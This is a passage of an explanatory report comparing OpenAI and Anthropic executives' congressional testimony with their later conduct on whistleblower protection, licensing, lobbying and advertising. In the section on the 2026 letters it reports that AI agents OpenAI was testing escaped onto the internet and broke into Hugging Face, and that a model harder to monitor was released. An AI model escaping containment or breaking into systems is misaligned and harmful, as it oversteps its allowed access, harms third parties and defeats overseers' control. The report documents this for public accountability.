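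Grassley turned the complaint about contracts into a bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which he introduced on May 15, 2025, with two Republicans and three Democrats, including Schatz, as cosponsors. His office's press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, blamed AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging disclosures to the government. Under the bill, a worker could report a dangerous flaw to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager. A worker whose employer retaliated could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

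Senator Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had backed the bill in a letter to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to go further by forbidding employers to use confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage disclosures, and by protecting people who go public after other channels have failed.

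LegisLetter's June 2026 update showed no action on the bill after the day it was introduced, and there is no sign that the committee has acted since. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The letters of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress sent more letters in response.

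The first request was bipartisan. On July 31, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked for a briefing but did not set a date for it (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

On August 10, Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, due August 24, and asked it to publish its logs. In their letter (Office of Representative Casar, 2026), they compared OpenAI's conduct with its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They wrote that in February OpenAI had released a model it rated high-risk for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards that the framework prescribed. OpenAI's reason was that the model could not act on its own for long periods, though the company admitted that it lacked robust tests for that ability.

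OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient" two days later and set a new deadline of September 15. The company had not released the logs, said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or explained how it had classified the models involved under its own framework. Much of the reply pointed to material already public. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI told Casar and Doris Matsui, who had also signed the August letter, that its engineers were building automated shutdown systems, but it had described that work before.

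Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2023 hearing, sent a letter on September 9 with seven questions, asking for answers by September 24. Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of dictating the terms on which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the breach. Citing the New York Times, he wrote that the groups had received data on a single week. Casar instead described six days of supervised access to records from June 26 to July 13. In both accounts, OpenAI decided what the two groups could examine. Blumenthal also asked why the company had released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor.

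None of these letters cites earlier testimony. The omission is most surprising in Blumenthal's letter, because Altman had told Blumenthal's own subcommittee about independent audits under oath. The press release for the letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), instead promotes a bill he introduced with Josh Hawley that would make developers of advanced AI submit product information to the Department of Energy before deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Blumenthal.

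Casar and 18 colleagues had meanwhile asked the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings. According to Common Dreams, they wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath. As members of the minority, they could not call the hearings themselves.

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI alleges a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*) and says they mishandled sensitive information.

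On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due November 13, and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter as drawing on press reports and OpenAI's August reply, with no mention of testimony. According to the letter, two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The August reply left those warnings out.

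In 2024 Kwon had assured senators that OpenAI's handbook banned retaliation against employees who raised concerns and allowed them to report to any government agency. The dismissals do not clearly break that assurance. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after finding disappearing messages between them and a researcher then at Redwood, which is not a government agency. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Grassley's bill might not have helped them either, since it protects reports to the government and to managers. As of early December 2026, no answer to the October letter appeared to be public.

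## Licensing and advertising: positions that changed after the hearing

Altman asked the Senate for regulation in May 2023. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading to be regulated. Three years later, Altman returned to Washington and asked Congress not to require government approval for new models. Senators who wanted a licensing law lost their most prominent supporter in the industry, though his change of opinion did not make his earlier testimony false.

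### What Altman asked for in 2023

Altman made three proposals to Kennedy, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforce safety standards and could revoke licences. Tests would check, for example, whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Auditors would be independent of both the company and the agency.

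Altman had been just as definite with Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, who compared AI systems to nuclear power plants and asked whether they should need a licence. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. He agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by revoking its licence. IBM's Christina Montgomery told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary.

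Altman proposed requiring a licence only for models above a threshold. He told Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest threshold would be the computing power used to train a model, but that he would rather base it on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents or changing people's beliefs. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would face lighter rules. He also told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the licence was for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things as well as people, and not for the models of 2023.

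Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman first answered that it might slow American companies until China overtook them. Gary Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which the rules do little except burden small competitors. Some critics suspected that OpenAI wanted this outcome.

Blumenthal and Hawley took up the licensing idea. In September 2023 they published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced AI, but Congress never enacted it.

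### Lobbying in Brussels and Sacramento

In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. In a September 2022 paper to European officials, the company had argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The high-risk label would have brought stricter duties.

OpenAI's two positions are compatible, even if it looks as if the company asked for rules in public and fought them in private. Altman had told Hirono that existing models did not need a licence, and GPT-3 was already old. Eight days after the hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. That remark is harder to reconcile with his enthusiasm for regulation, though he took it back within days.

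California's SB 1047 was a better test of whether Altman stood by what he had told the Senate. The 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used enormous computing power. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill did not require a licence, so on that point it was weaker than what Altman had proposed.

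OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In August 2024 its strategy chief, Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and doubted that Congress would act. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

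OpenAI could fairly reply that Altman had proposed a federal agency, not a Californian one. But the federal bills that OpenAI endorsed that summer, including one to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law, would not have introduced licensing either. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. The following March, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers.

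### The 2025 hearing

When Altman testified again on May 8, 2025, Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the EU's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript.

A licence that requires a model to pass tests before release is a form of prior approval, so this is the clearest reversal in his testimony. The wording of the question partly excuses him, because a person can want a licensing system and still fear a heavy-handed one. But he did not mention licensing or suggest a lighter version of it.

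Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, and that some policy was good. But he said that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. He did not say what he had learned, and Schatz moved on to another witness.

Altman's other answers also favored light regulation. In 2023 he had proposed requiring independent audits, but when John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked about voluntary evaluations by outsiders, he called external testing an important part of OpenAI's process and did not ask Congress to require it. He told Maria Cantwell of Washington that he did not think the industry needed the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, though it could be helpful. He told Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that complying with 50 sets of state rules would be very difficult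 and that he wanted one "light touch" federal framework.

Some of Altman's written answers were less clear. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration. Altman didn't say yes or no, but replied that it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use" of AI. Asked about a different set, from a 2024 summit in Seoul, he wrote that OpenAI remained committed to fulfilling them.

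Altman also told Ted Budd of North Carolina that OpenAI would release an open-source model that summer, and on August 5 it released two that anyone could download and run. His forecast about AGI is harder to check than that promise. In his prepared statement, he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029, but he also called AGI "a weakly defined term". Unless Congress and OpenAI agree on a definition, they could still disagree after that date about whether he was right.

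### Testing without approval

In June 2026 Altman urged Congress to reject bills that would require developers to get federal approval before releasing a model. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to people familiar with his message. Altman wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and more government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days of testing before release.

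By then Altman's objection seemed to extend beyond Europe's version of prior approval. He still wanted the government to test for the kinds of danger he had described in 2023, but he no longer wanted it to be able to stop a release. In July he supported federal legislation, which fits his request to Lummis for a single national framework but does not amount to support for a licence.

The main reasons OpenAI has given are competition with China and the burden of conflicting state laws. Competition with China cannot fully explain the change, because Altman gave Welch the same warning about China while he was still proposing the agency, though he may have come to give it more weight. His critics' explanation is that OpenAI risked little by supporting regulation until legislators began writing bills. The politics had also changed. Blumenthal's subcommittee was looking for rules to write in 2023,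 while Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by attacking regulation. Altman's position suited the chair both times, which is reason for some suspicion but doesn't show that he was insincere.

Altman had no legal duty to keep his 2023 opinion or to tell the subcommittee that he had dropped it. His answer to Schatz suggests that he changed his mind after the 2023 hearing. Requiring executives to stand by every opinion would also be a bad rule, because they would then offer Congress only opinions too vague to abandon. Altman did have a political obligation to give the senators a better explanation than one sentence about how the world works.

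### "I wouldn't say never"

Hawley was the first senator in 2023 to press Altman about advertising. He asked whether senators should worry about companies making money from an AI system that could predict exactly what would grab each person's attention. Altman said they should, but that OpenAI did not have an "ad-based business model" and so was not trying to build profiles of its users or get them to use ChatGPT more. He said OpenAI would love them to use it less, because it was short of chips.

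Ossoff got a similar answer when he warned Altman about products that keep children on their screens. Altman said that OpenAI tried not to design for maximum engagement and that "we're not an advertising-based model".

Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey asked Altman whether OpenAI would ever run ads. "I wouldn't say never," Altman replied. He said there might be people OpenAI wanted to serve for whom no other business model worked, though he really liked subscriptions. A year later, at Harvard, he called advertising a "last resort".

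KESQ's *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT began to carry ads in early 2026. OpenAI announced them on January 16 and began testing them on February 9 with adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. Altman said that many people wanted to use a lot of AI without paying for it, which was close to the reason he had given Booker.

Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Altman and the heads of six other AI companies on January 22. He worried that people might not be able to tell ads from a chatbot's answers, and that companies could exploit users' emotional attachment to chatbots and the private information users shared with them. OpenAI started its test three days before his February 12 deadline for replies. Markey had sent Altman written questions after the 2025 hearing, but they dealt mostly with data centres and the safe use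 of AI, and did not mention advertising.

OpenAI's announcement had already addressed several of these worries. The company said it would label ads and keep them separate from answers, and that advertisers would not see people's conversations or influence what ChatGPT said. It said it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics, or to users it believed were under 18. It also said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

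OpenAI's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August and now reach 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August, when it began to allow some health and finance ads. Allowing these ads does not necessarily break the promise about sensitive topics, since an ad for a health product can appear in a conversation about something else.

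Altman described OpenAI's business to Ossoff as it was in 2023, accurately as far as anyone has shown, and then told Booker in the same hearing that it might change. He therefore did not break a promise to the Senate, though quoting only the answer to Ossoff can make it look as if he did.

Quoting only the answer to Booker is unfair in the other direction. Hawley and Ossoff had asked about manipulation and the safety of children, and Altman offered the lack of advertising as a reason to worry less about OpenAI. That reason no longer applies, because ChatGPT now shows ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that ChatGPT chooses an ad by interpreting what a user wants over several turns of a conversation. When the ad test began, OpenAI said it would also use past chats and responses to ads, though users could turn this personalisation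 off. The result is close to what Hawley was asking about, though OpenAI might not call it a profile.

In October, OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT's image generator, with safeguards that judge whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026). These safeguards may well protect people, but they also require software to assess a user's emotional state before deciding whether to show an ad.

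The claim about engagement has held up less well than the one about ads. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the head of ChatGPT had set staff a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. More daily users does not necessarily mean more hours per user, but the goal is far from Altman's stated wish in 2023 that people would use the product less. He attributed that wish to a shortage of chips, so senators could have asked what OpenAI would want once it had enough.

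### Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on July 25, 2023, ten weeks after Altman. He was presumably also under oath, since the Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses.

Amodei recommended securing the supply of advanced chips and paying for research into how to measure what AI systems can do. He also wanted new models to pass a tough set of safety tests, some run by outsiders and government security experts, "before they can be released to the public at all". He left open whether a new agency should be in charge, but in substance he was asking for prior approval, as Altman had.

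Anthropic later moved away from that position too. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047 so that the state would mostly punish companies after a disaster instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand. It also asked them to drop the plan for a new regulator. After they made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

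In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and called for a federal transparency standard. That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI had instead asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements. So Anthropic was more willing than OpenAI to support binding rules, but neither California bill would have required a model to pass a government test before release. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, the same accusation Altman faced in 2023.

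Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after Amodei testified. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that stopping alone would not help if less careful competitors carried on. It promised regular risk reports instead, and said it would consider delaying development under narrower conditions.

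This does not make Amodei's testimony false. The policy did not exist when he testified, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. But by the standard applied to Altman, withdrawing the pledge to pause was more serious than changing an opinion about licensing. People could reasonably have relied on the pledge when they decided to work for Anthropic or trust it, and competition was the most predictable reason for breaking it.

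Anthropic has left open the possibility of changing its position on advertising, much as Altman did. In February 2026, days before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, it announced that its chatbot Claude would remain ad-free, but said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.
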